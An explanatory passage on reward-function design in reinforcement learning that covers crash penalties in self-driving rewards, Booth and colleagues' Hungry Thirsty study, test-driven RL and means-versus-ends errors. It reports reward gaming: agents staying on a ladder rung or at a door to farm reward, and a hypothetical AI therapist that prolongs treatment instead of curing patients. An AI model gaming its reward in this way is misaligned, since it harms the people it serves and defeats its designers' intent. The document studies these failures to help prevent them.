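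The trade-off also depends on how often the agent receives each term. In a project named CIRL, the simulated car received its speed in km/h as a reward ten times a second and lost 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. At 60 km/h it received 600 a second, so the penalty for a collision cancelled the reward from only a sixth of a second of driving. Running the simulator at twenty steps a second would have doubled the reward for each second of driving and left the penalty unchanged.

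CIRL's discount factor of 0.9 weakened the penalty further. At ten steps a second, a reward five seconds away keeps about 0.5% of its weight, so a crash five seconds ahead counts as −0.5 instead of −100 when the car decides whether to brake. Most of the projects Knox and colleagues describe used a discount factor of 0.99, but their time steps ranged from a thirtieth of a second to two seconds. A reward ten seconds away keeps 5% of its weight with the shortest steps and 95% with the longest.

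Terms can also overlap. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills, the reward function penalises a dented bumper twice. Deleting either term would leave some outcomes unpenalised, because the collision term also covers injuries to other people and the repair term also covers worn brakes. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision term into harm to people and animals, damage to other property, and damage to the car, and dropping the last part because the repair term already covers it.

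Even a weight with clear units and no overlap works only by changing which of the available behaviours has the highest return. Without discounting, the delivery robot's hurried trip returns 14 minus the bump weight and the careful trip returns 14, so the careful trip has the higher return at any positive bump weight. If the owner opens a shortcut that lets the hurried robot arrive in two steps instead of three, still with one bump, the hurried trip's return rises to 16 minus the bump weight. The hurried trip then has the higher return at any weight below 2, including a weight of 1, which would have produced a careful robot before the shortcut opened.

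Yu, Wu and Ke (2026), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, report a misleading weight in a standard benchmark. In the Walker-Run task, a simulated two-legged robot has to run while staying upright and at full height. The benchmark's reward function is

((3 × height + uprightness) / 4) × ((5 × speed + 1) / 6)

where each word stands for a score on that objective. Height has three times the weight of uprightness, yet the trained robot kept its torso upright and ran too low. The extended version of the paper (2025) gives its average torso height as 1.12, against a target of 1.2, and its uprightness as 0.97, where 0.9 was enough. A likely explanation is that a slight crouch cost the robot little of its height score and helped it run faster.

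### How large should a crash penalty be?

One way to see what a weight implies is to calculate the point at which the agent has nothing to gain or lose by acting. Suppose a car's reward function gives +1 per kilometre and −100 per crash, and a parked car gets 0. If the car crashes with probability q on each kilometre, its expected reward per kilometre is

1 − 100q

This equals zero when q is 1/100, so the agent is indifferent between staying parked and driving with one crash every 100 kilometres. A car that crashed every 150 kilometres would earn a net reward of 50 per crash, so under this reward function it should drive.

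With a penalty of P, the break-even point is one crash every P kilometres. To match a human crash rate, the penalty must therefore equal the number of kilometres people drive per crash. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017) gives US rates for 2014–2015, based on police-recorded crashes.

| Age of driver | Crashes per 100 million miles | Kilometres per crash, and matching penalty |
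|---|---|---|
| 16–17 | 1,432 | 112,000 |
| 50–59 | 315 | 511,000 |
| 60–69 | 241 | 668,000 |

The penalty would have to be about 511,000 instead of 100 to match drivers in their fifties. Newer figures for drivers of all ages give a similar result. The National Safety Council, a US non-profit organisation, reproduces a government estimate that 10.9 million vehicles were in police-reported crashes in 2024. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* puts that year's deaths at 39,345, or 1.20 per 100 million miles, which implies about 3.28 trillion miles of driving. That is one crash per vehicle roughly every 480,000 kilometres.

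It is less clear which human crash rate the penalty should match. The United States lets 16-year-olds drive, and they crash once every 112,000 kilometres. This suggests that driving at that crash rate is better than not driving, so the penalty should be below 112,000. The country also forbids drunk driving. Knox and colleagues estimate that a drunk 16- or 17-year-old has 37 times the usual risk for that age, or one crash about every 3,000 kilometres, so the penalty should be above 3,000. Someone who wants a self-driving car to stay parked unless it is at least as safe as a driver in their fifties needs a penalty of 511,000. All three numbers come from reasonable interpretations of how people treat risk, and the largest is about 170 times the smallest.

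A single penalty is also the same for a fatal crash as for one that injures nobody. Among drivers in their fifties, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety counts 1.25 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. About one in every 250 crashes is fatal, and most of the others injure nobody.

Large penalties can also slow learning, and Knox warns about clipping, in which the training software limits each reward to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, a penalty of 1,000,000 for a crash becomes the same size as a reward of 1 for arriving.

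### What published driving rewards imply

Knox and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to published work. They collected every paper they could find on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving from leading robotics and machine learning venues, 13 in all, and added six from respected venues that focus more on driving. They arbitrarily chose ten of the 19 for close study, wrote to the researchers for missing details, and applied eight "sanity checks". They regard failing any of the first five as a fault in the reward function and failing any of the last three as a warning sign.

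| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Extra rewards for how to drive, with no assurance that they leave the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; none of the 8 studied closely discussed its safety |
| 2. Preference order | A higher return for a trip that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Risk tolerance | A break-even crash rate higher than people would accept | 9 of 9 |
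| 4. Loopholes | Learned behaviour that raises the return but is undesirable | No catastrophic case, one mild one |
| 5. Missing attributes | No term for an outcome that matters | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count given |
| 7. Trial and error | Adjusting the reward function until the agent behaves well | 8 of 8 whose authors described their process |
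| 8. Incomplete description | A paper that omits part of the reward function, discount factor, time step or rules for ending an episode | 9 of 10 |

The shaping rewards encouraged habits such as staying in the centre of the lane, overtaking and not changing lanes. These habits often help, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. The mild loophole came from a racing game in which the researchers rewarded cars for keeping to the middle of the track. The cars stayed there even where a different line would have been better.

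For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They left out one of the ten projects because collisions seemed impossible in its task. Under seven of the other nine reward functions, the car that crashed got the higher return. Under CARLA's reward function, it got 501 on a one-kilometre route, nearly all of it for driving the first 500 metres, while the parked car got 0.

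The third check adds a successful trip and asks how often driving must succeed to be as good as staying parked. One of the two reward functions that passed the second check was for crossing an intersection. It gave −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues calculated returns of 0.8 for a success, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for a car that waits until its 20 seconds run out. If p is the probability of success, driving breaks even when

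0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

The solution is p ≈ 0.835, or about one crash in every six crossings. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so this is one crash per 0.11 kilometres. The other reward function, for driving through a crowd, breaks even at one crash per 1.02 kilometres. Both crash rates are thousands of times higher than the estimate for a drunk teenage driver.

The intersection project also shows that the same weight can have a different effect when the task changes. In a version where parked vehicles or other objects blocked the car's view, the time limit was 60 seconds instead of 20. This raises the total penalty for waiting from 1 to 3. If everything else stays the same, driving then gives the same average reward as waiting when about one crossing in three ends in a crash. To bring the break-even crash rate in the 20-second version down to that of drivers in their fifties, the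 designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 46 million.

These calculations depend on assumptions. Knox and colleagues ignored discounting, guessed some route lengths and compared crossing intersections with ordinary driving, although a kilometre of intersections is more dangerous than a kilometre of road. They also warn against judging the racing game by the standards of real traffic. These issues are unlikely to explain a several-thousand-fold gap in the crash rate. The count of missing attributes is more subjective because it relies on their own list of what matters in driving, which includes fuel, wear on the car, obeying the law and the passengers' experience.

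Researchers might defend a low crash penalty on the grounds that an agent that crashes often may otherwise learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can begin training with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves, so that the final reward function still reflects how bad a crash is.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the context of Autonomous Driving*, a 2024 survey, found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards. It also notes that the checks are hard to apply by hand. A designer can compare two simple trips with a few lines of arithmetic, but nobody can list every undesirable behaviour that a reward function might encourage in city traffic.

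### Measuring the effect of a weight

A designer who cannot predict what a weight will do can train agents with several values and compare them. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, did this with two of the strongest learning algorithms of the time. They used four simulated tasks: swinging a pole upright on a cart, and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid robot. The reward at each step was

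(1 − α) × task reward + α × number of safety constraints satisfied

where α is a number from 0 to 1. They trained each agent for 30,000 episodes and repeated each run with five random seeds. As α rose, the agents soon began to respect the constraints, but putting too much weight on safety quickly made them worse at the task. The safety term was a count, so α = 0.5 did not mean that safety and the task mattered equally. At the same α, a task with more constraints offers more reward for satisfying them.

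Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend recording each objective separately, because a single total can hide which one the agent has sacrificed. The Walker-Run result is a more recent example of this problem.

A designer can try several weights to see what results are possible, but someone still has to choose among them. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that the owners of real systems often have no clear idea what they want to optimise. Once an agent improves one measure, the owners discover others that it should have protected. Much of the work of applying reinforcement learning therefore goes into deciding how to trade off objectives.

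### When people have no exact trade-off to report

One way to set the trade-off is to price every outcome in dollars, so that the designer can add up the terms without choosing weights. Knox and colleagues note that governments already do this for the risk of death: in 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. At the 2024 US death rate, that comes to about 14 cents per mile of driving. Other outcomes, such as breaking a traffic law or frightening a passenger by braking late but safely, have no such price. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, a day in court or time in prison.

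Even progress toward a destination is hard to value. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. A reward proportional to distance gives both the same average score, although most passengers would prefer the second taxi. Changing the weight on distance cannot fix this, because the reward would still be proportional to distance.

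Yu and colleagues argue that people often settle for an option that is good enough on every objective rather than look for the best possible balance. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. A driver, for example, wants to arrive within a certain time, safely, legally and in reasonable comfort, and does not calculate how many seconds a smoother turn is worth. A designer who thinks this way can state a threshold for each objective more easily than a weight.

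#### Test-driven reinforcement learning

In their method, test-driven reinforcement learning, the designer writes two kinds of test for a whole trajectory. A pass-fail test checks whether the trajectory meets a requirement. For Walker-Run, the torso must stay upright and above a height of 1.2 at every step, and the average speed must be at least 8. An indicative test gives a number that helps the agent improve, such as the average speed or the number of steps spent upright. During training, the program compares pairs of past trajectories by the following rules:

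1. If both pass every pass-fail test, they are equally good.
2. Otherwise, the one that passes more tests is better.
3. If they pass the same number but not the same tests, the program looks first at the test that past trajectories have passed least often, and the one that passes it is better.
4. If they pass exactly the same tests, the program compares their indicative scores, starting with the objective that training has improved least so far.

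A neural network then learns a return R for each trajectory from these comparisons. It estimates the probability that trajectory A is better than trajectory B as

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

A second network divides each trajectory's return among its steps, so that an ordinary learning algorithm can use the shares as rewards. The designer doesn't set any weights. Yu and colleagues prove that this kind of training never moves a policy further from the goal if the return always ranks trajectories by how close they are to passing every test. But the program can't measure that distance, and the comparison rules are only a plausible substitute.

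The table shows the main results for three running robots. The two test-driven versions differ in how they keep the learned return stable.

| Task and measure | Target | Benchmark's own reward | Test-driven, early stop | Test-driven, gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run, uprightness | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Walker-Run, height | 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Walker-Run, speed | 8 | 6.80 | 6.78 | 6.45 |
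| Cheetah-Run, speed | 10 | 9.44 | 9.56 | 9.88 |
| Quadruped-Run, speed | 5 | 3.95 | 4.00 | 4.56 |

The test-driven walkers met both posture targets, and one of them was as fast as the robot that learned from the benchmark's reward. Adding an objective was also simple. When the researchers added a test that the torso must reach a height of 1.5 at some point, the walker learned to run in repeated jumps. However, the test-driven agents improved more slowly early in training, and in Walker-Run their movements were less steady. With a different learning algorithm, PPO, the method did much worse than the benchmark's rewards on some tasks.

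No agent in the table reached its speed target. The extended paper also gives those targets inconsistently, since its list of tests swaps the figures for the cheetah and the quadruped.

#### Choosing the thresholds

Setting thresholds also involves trade-offs. In the extended paper, Yu and colleagues varied the required speed and uprightness for Walker-Run. With a speed target of 8, raising the uprightness threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 cut the robot's speed from 7.34 to 5.55. A designer who picked 0.99 because it seemed suitably strict would have given up about a quarter of the speed without comparing the two objectives. At a speed target of 2, the same change made almost no difference to speed, so a strict threshold's effect on speed depends on the other thresholds. Results also vary by chance. With the same thresholds of 8 and 0.9, the main experiment produced speeds of only 6.78 and 6.45.

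The experiments did not examine whether designers can choose good thresholds for a new task. Yu and colleagues wrote the tests by hand from the same quantities that the benchmark's rewards use, and the benchmark's designers had already decided which quantities mattered. The rules also implicitly weight the objectives, because each pass-fail test counts as one point. Splitting a safety requirement into three tests would make it worth three points, while a single speed test would be worth one.

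This approach is especially ill-suited to crash risk. A test of a single trip can check whether the car crashed, but not whether it crashes less than once every 511,000 kilometres. The method aims for a policy that passes every test on every trip, which would mean never crashing, and no car on a public road can guarantee that. Training would still have to balance a late arrival against a slightly higher chance of a crash, and the learned return would determine that trade-off without a designer having chosen it.

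## What mistakes do people make when they write reward functions?

A finished reward function doesn't show how its faults arose, so the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined reveal little about their designers' thinking. In a 2023 study, Booth and colleagues watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning write reward functions for a small simulated task. More than half submitted a function that described the wrong task.

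### Trial and error

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners about the last reward function they had designed, and 22 (92%) had used trial and error. In 2026, Shi and Knox still described trial and error as common among experts.

Most respondents judged a reward function by its results. Eighteen watched the agent after training, and 15 plotted some measure of its performance. Only two scored example trajectories, which is a direct way to check whether a function ranks good behaviour above bad. Muslimani and colleagues point out that testing a reward function by training an agent takes a lot of resources and may leave the designer with a function that works only for one algorithm or environment.

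When an agent performs poorly, it is also hard to tell whether the reward function is wrong or the algorithm failed to learn from a good one. When performance stalled, 13 respondents changed the reward function and 11 changed the algorithm or its settings. Some did both, and so adjusted each to fit the other.

### The Hungry Thirsty task

The task in the study comes from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009). An agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. At each step it can move, eat or drink. A meal keeps it fed for one step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

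In Booth and colleagues' version, an episode lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps the agent spends fed. The best policy is to go to the water when thirsty and to the food otherwise. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The simplest choice is the task metric itself, which gives 1 when the agent is fed and 0 when it is hungry.

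Each participant had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. They read the rules first, thought aloud as they worked, and could train as many agents as time allowed. The food and water moved to new corners for each new agent, and the reward function was supposed to work for every layout. The first 12 participants used a 6 × 6 grid. They struggled, so Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

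Booth and colleagues counted participants as experts if they had taken a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth. All 30 came from four US research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were master's students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. Engineers with years of practice might have done better.

### Reward functions for the wrong task

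Booth and colleagues checked each submission with value iteration, which calculates the best policy from the rules of the environment instead of learning it by trial and error. They then compared how much the agent ate under this policy with how much it ate under the best policy for the task metric. Slow or unlucky learning could not cause a failure, so a failure meant that the reward function and the participant's discount factor together favoured the wrong behaviour.

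When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submissions (83%) passed. When they were in opposite corners, where the walk between them is longest, only 14 (47%) did. The other 16 participants (53%) had written reward functions that did not encode the task in every layout. Many of these functions would have looked correct to someone who tested them only on an easy layout.

All but one of the participants (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone. They had a reason to try it, because shaping can speed up learning on this task and Booth and colleagues offered a $10 bonus to the ten participants whose agents performed best over the whole of training.

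Participants tried an average of about four reward functions each. Half identified a specific problem at least once before making a change. Others guessed, including one who gave a state "some arbitrary small value".

### Ranking states by how good they seem

The most common way to choose the four numbers, described by 25 participants (83%), was to judge how good each state was and give better states higher rewards. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, or that the agent would spend longer in some states than in others. This matters because a small reward that the agent can collect at every step may add up to more than a large one that takes many steps to reach.

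Participant P25 reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, being hungry and thirsty was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The table compares the resulting reward function with the task metric and with participant P23's function.

| State | Task metric | P25 | P23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
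| Fed, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

P25's numbers look sensible one at a time, but the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink forever. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller grid, and the agent has just reached the food without becoming thirsty. On average it can eat for ten steps. It spends nine of them fed and not thirsty, and becomes thirsty on the tenth. It then walks nine steps back to the water, hungry and thirsty. Without discounting, these 19 steps earn

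9 × 1 + 1 × (−0.35) + 9 × (−1) = −0.35

An agent that spends the same 19 steps drinking is always hungry but never thirsty, so it earns

19 × 0.3 = 5.7

The agent can't make up the difference on the walk from the water to the food, because it earns at most 0.3 per step, the same as for drinking, and −1 per step if it becomes thirsty on the way. It therefore gets a higher return by never eating, even though eating is the purpose of the task.

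The next table repeats the calculation for all three reward functions and for the shortest distance on the smaller grid, which is three steps.

| Reward function | Food 9 steps away: eat and return | Food 9 steps away: drink | Food 3 steps away: eat and return | Food 3 steps away: drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task metric | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| P25 | −0.35 | 5.7 | 5.65 | 3.9 |
| P23 | 9.05 | 9.5 | 9.35 | 6.5 |

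With P25's function, eating appears to be better when the food is close, but the risk of becoming thirsty on the way cancels most of the advantage, so the two plans are nearly equal. P23's function clearly favours eating when the food is close and drinking when it is far away. This matches Booth and colleagues' finding that the function encoded the task with adjacent corners but not with opposite ones.

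P23 was one of the few who had thought about how rewards accumulate. They said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. But their own function gave 0.5 for that state. They knew the principle, but working out how large a reward is safe in every layout also takes a calculation like the one above.

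P25's function needs more than one fix. If the reward for being hungry but not thirsty were 0 instead of 0.3, drinking would earn 0, but the eating trip would still earn −0.35. The penalty for being hungry and thirsty is also too large, because the agent receives it at every step of the walk back. Another participant, P5, noticed and corrected this problem in their own function.

P25's ranking of the states was harmless. The rewards −0.1, 0, −0.05 and 1.0 keep the four states in the same order, but with them the eating trip earns 8.05 and drinking earns 0. This may be why ranking states didn't always lead to failure. 25 participants ranked states and 14 submitted a valid function, so at least nine must have done both. Booth and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that neglecting accumulation was the main cause of invalid functions, but they did not test this, for instance by teaching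 some participants to add up rewards first.

Booth and colleagues cite earlier work by Knox and Peter Stone that found the same habit in non-experts. When these people gave an agent rewards as it learned, they judged its immediate behaviour with little regard for how the rewards would add up.

### Reward functions that suit one algorithm

A designer can fit a reward function to the learning algorithm or group of settings used for testing, so that it encodes the task correctly but does badly with others. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, a term that usually describes a model that fits its training data closely but does badly on new data.

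To measure how widespread the problem could be, they let each of the four rewards take one of nine values between −1 and 1, then removed functions that gave too much reward for being hungry but not thirsty. This left 5,196 functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state. They repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates (the learning rate sets how much each new experience changes the estimates), and ranked the functions by how much the agents ate during training.

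They also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks: PPO, A2C and DDQN. These take longer to train, so this test used only 107 reward functions that participants had tried in the study and that encoded the task in easy layouts.

The table shows the correlation between the rankings before and after each change. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

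| What changed | Number of reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, each of the other five pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that if one reward function outperforms another at a discount factor of 0.99, the chance that it will also do so at 0.8 is only about 54%. For some functions, changing the discount factor made a very large difference. One function gave −1 in every state except when the agent was fed and not thirsty, where it gave 0.1. Over 1,000 new training runs, agents that learned from it were fed for about 47 steps per episode at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about six at 0.99.

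The correlations probably overstate the problem. Many of the 5,196 functions may not encode the task, and changing the discount factor can change which policy is best under a given function. Changing the learning rate doesn't change the best policy, so its correlation of 0.11 is cleaner evidence. Testing only ten agents per function also makes the rankings noisy, which pulls the correlations toward zero. One function scored 232,055 fed steps over 5,000 episodes with DDQN in the original test, but averaged about 139,000 in 30 new runs. It still did far better with DDQN than with A2C, where it averaged about 15,000.

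#### How the task metric performed

The plain task metric was the best of the 107 reward functions for both PPO and A2C, although nearly all the participants wrote a different one. DDQN and Q-learning did better with other functions.

Of the 5,196 reward functions, the best for Q-learning at a discount factor of 0.99 gave 0.5 when the agent was fed and −0.05 when it was hungry. In 1,000 new runs at each of the other two discount factors, it did at least as well as the function that had originally come first at that discount factor. The 0.99 function equals the task metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. Because every episode has the same length, it ranks policies in the same order as the metric.

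The small negative reward may have helped the agent explore. Singh and colleagues suggest this explanation for a similar result in their own experiments. Q-learning starts with estimates close to zero, so after an action leads to a negative reward, untried actions look better. But even this function fell well behind the best alternative at the higher learning rate.

#### Overfitting by the participants

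Booth and colleagues then looked for overfitting in the study itself. They took the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layouts, and retrained agents on all of their functions with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a function the participant had tried and rejected beat the submitted one by a clear margin (20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, or four per episode) with at least one algorithm.

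In one extreme case, P20 rejected a reward function that kept a DDQN agent fed for about 28 steps per episode. P20 instead submitted a function with rewards as large as 100, which kept the agent fed for about 0.2 steps per episode.

The 68% figure uses a generous definition, since a rejected function only had to win with at least one of the three algorithms. When Booth and colleagues compared averages over all three, the share fell to 46%. They also didn't use the participants' own algorithms and settings in this test, so the results can't show whether a participant fitted the reward function to their algorithm or simply picked the worse function.

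Overfitting a reward function can also make research results hard to interpret. If a team tunes a reward function while developing an algorithm, then removes one component of the algorithm and finds that the agent performs worse, the component may be useful, or the team may only have tuned the reward function to the complete algorithm. Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward function to state the problem and another that can be adjusted to help a particular algorithm learn.

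### How far the findings extend

These results all come from one small task. It was easier than most real projects in that the rules were known, there was a clear task metric, and participants had only four numbers to choose, but harder in that they had an hour and an unfamiliar interface. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often engineers make these mistakes, but the study does show that people can make them even when the rules are simple and the goal is clear.

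More recent work suggests that automating trial and error doesn't remove the problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes reward functions, agents train on them, and the model revises the functions based on the results. The gains shrank after the first few rounds, probably because most later revisions only adjusted weights.

Two of the researchers also watched videos of the trained agents. In tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the available score on the benchmark's own reward function, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned similar scores. Only two people rated the videos, but hopping backwards is clearly unnatural. The fault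 was therefore in the benchmark's human-written reward function, and a better search would not have corrected it. In another task, a simulated robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

### False beliefs about the environment

The participants in the Hungry Thirsty study knew the rules of the environment, but designers of real systems may be wrong about what the agent can do or what its actions will cause. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) analyses this kind of error. In its model, a designer starts with expectations about which states the agent should visit and which it should avoid. The designer then imagines how the agent would behave under a given reward function and chooses one that seems to meet those expectations. The reward function is misspecified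 if a policy that is optimal in the real environment breaks at least one of these expectations.

In one example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the agent can do nothing afterwards. The supervisor has mixed up the switches, so they give a higher reward for pressing the unsafe one. The agent maximises this reward and ends up in the unsafe state. A higher reward for pressing the other switch would lead to the safe state, but the supervisor would reject it as a mistake.

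Mechergui and Sreedharan use this example to prove that sometimes no reward function is correct in both the designer's picture of the environment and the real one. They conclude that it makes no sense in such cases to look for the designer's one "true" reward function. In the example, the designer's expectation that the agent will reach the safe state is the same in both environments.

The proof assumes that reward functions depend only on the current state and the action. Since the agent also can't act after pressing a switch, the supervisor can only reward pressing one switch or the other. If the reward could also depend on the next state, the supervisor could reward the outcome instead of the action, giving 1 for arriving in the safe state. The agent would then learn to press the correct switch whatever the supervisor believed.

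That solution doesn't help when a false belief makes the designer leave something out. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that people may ignore states that they think the agent can't reach, such as a robot ending up on top of a table. Similarly, the designer of the delivery robot might believe that the fire door is too heavy for the robot to open, and so include no penalty for opening it. If the robot can push the door open at high speed, and the route through it is shorter, the robot will learn to set off the alarm on every trip.

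Mechergui and Sreedharan tested such errors in five kinds of grid world. In one, the robot could use a movable walkway that the designer didn't know about. In another, the designer was wrong about where the puddles were. They compared two responses to a flawed reward function. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the written function as evidence of what the designer wants, broke between about one and six expectations on average, depending on the environment. Their own method asks the designer whether the robot should visit or avoid particular states, and needed between about one and 14 questions on average.

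No people took part in these tests. The program looked up the correct answers to its questions, and it had information about the designer's false beliefs from the start. The results therefore show that false beliefs can make a reward function fail, but not how often real designers hold such beliefs or how well they would answer the questions.

### Means rewarded as if they were ends

In the Hungry Thirsty task, water is useful only because it allows the agent to eat. P25's function rewarded the agent for not being thirsty even if it never ate, and so treated a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a small error of this kind can ruin a policy.

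The delivery robot can illustrate their three-state example. The robot waits in the mail room, where its reward is 0 per step. At each step, a parcel arrives with a 1% chance, and the robot goes to the recipient's door. Its reward there is -1 per step because it blocks the corridor. It can deliver the parcel for a reward of 100 and return to the mail room, or stay at the door for any number of steps.

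A full round takes 102 steps on average: 100 in the mail room, one at the door and one for the delivery. It earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer wants to encourage progress and changes the reward at the door from −1 to 5, a twentieth of the reward for a delivery. A full round then earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, but a robot that stays at the door earns 5 per step. The best policy under the new function is to stay at the door forever. Under the original function, this policy earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

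Any reward at the door above about 0.99, not just 5, makes it better for the robot to stay there, even though 0.99 is less than 1% of the reward for a delivery. This is because the robot can collect the reward at the door on every step, while each delivery sends it back to the mail room for a long wait.

#### The theorem

Marklund and colleagues state the result in terms of the difference between a state's reward and its value. The door has a low reward but a high value, because a delivery is one step away. A person who judges the door by its prospects might give it a reward that partly reflects its value. Marklund and colleagues describe the resulting function as a mixture:

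mixed reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the designer has confused the two. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the best policy under the mixed reward is the worst policy under the true reward, provided that the final reward is large enough and the opportunities to earn it are rare enough.

The order of these conditions matters because, in any one version of the example, a small enough β does no harm. The conditions in the proof, in the extended version by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), imply that the delivery robot goes wrong once β exceeds about 2%. This threshold is roughly the chance of a parcel at each step (0.01) plus the reciprocal of the reward for a delivery (also 0.01). It shrinks toward zero as parcels become rarer and deliveries more valuable.

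The theorem covers only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in larger environments where the agent can't often return to high-reward states but can easily stay in or return to states with high value but low reward. They acknowledge that real reward functions are unlikely to be exact mixtures of this kind and leave a more general theorem to future work.

#### Means and ends in people's choices

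The same confusion can arise when a program learns the reward function from people's choices. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like the taste, or may dislike it but care about their health, and the program can mistake one reason for the other. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by their long-term prospects, but the program assumes they are comparing immediate rewards, the program learns the value function instead of the reward function. In the three-state example, this again produces the worst policy.

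Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari video games with reward functions learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned function gave a high reward for climbing, and the agent stayed on the top rung instead of going on to the key. It could collect that reward indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

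Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that treats compulsive hand washing. Human therapists ask patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the reward function rewards each short period of resistance, the AI can earn more by repeating the first exercise forever than by curing the patient, because a cured patient stops coming. A provider would probably notice and correct this fault, but the corrected function might reward some other intermediate step.

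#### When rewarding a means helps

Rewarding a means to a goal isn't always a mistake. In the original Hungry Thirsty experiments, Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on agents that lived for 75,000 continuous steps. Many functions led to more eating than the best function that ignored thirst, and all of these gave a hungry agent less reward when it was also thirsty. A difference of 0.04 worked best. Some functions with stronger incentives kept the agent free of thirst for much longer but left it less time to eat.

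The best function gave a reward of −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty. This gave the agent a reason to drink, but it still lost a little reward at every step it stayed at the water without eating.

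## Why can rewarding only real success slow learning?

Some reward functions in the Hungry Thirsty study described the wrong task, so more training could not have fixed them. But a reward function can also describe a task perfectly and still make it very slow to learn. The delivery robot's sparse reward is 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise, so the robot receives 0 whatever it does until its first delivery. Until then, the reward doesn't distinguish a step towards the recipient's office from a step away from it, so the robot moves at random until it delivers a parcel by accident.

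### A search that leaves no trace

Suppose the robot starts in the mail room and has to pass eight junctions in a row, each with two doors. The correct door leads onwards, and the wrong one leads back to the mail room. A robot that picks doors at random has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight right. *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) calculates that a random search through this layout takes 3 × 2^(n−2) − 2 moves on average, where n is the number of places, including the start and the goal. With eight junctions, n is 10 and the average is 766 moves. With 18 junctions it is 786,430, because each extra junction roughly doubles the search.

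Q-learning, the simple algorithm from the Hungry Thirsty experiments, does no better here if its estimates start at zero. It normally picks the action with the highest estimated value. When chance plays no part in the environment, it can update an estimate after each action as follows:

new estimate = reward + γ × best estimate in the next state

Until the first delivery, every update gives 0 + γ × 0 = 0. The estimates therefore stay at zero whichever doors the robot tries, and it has to choose at random. The first delivery changes only the estimate for the last door. On later trips, the information spreads back towards the mail room one junction at a time.

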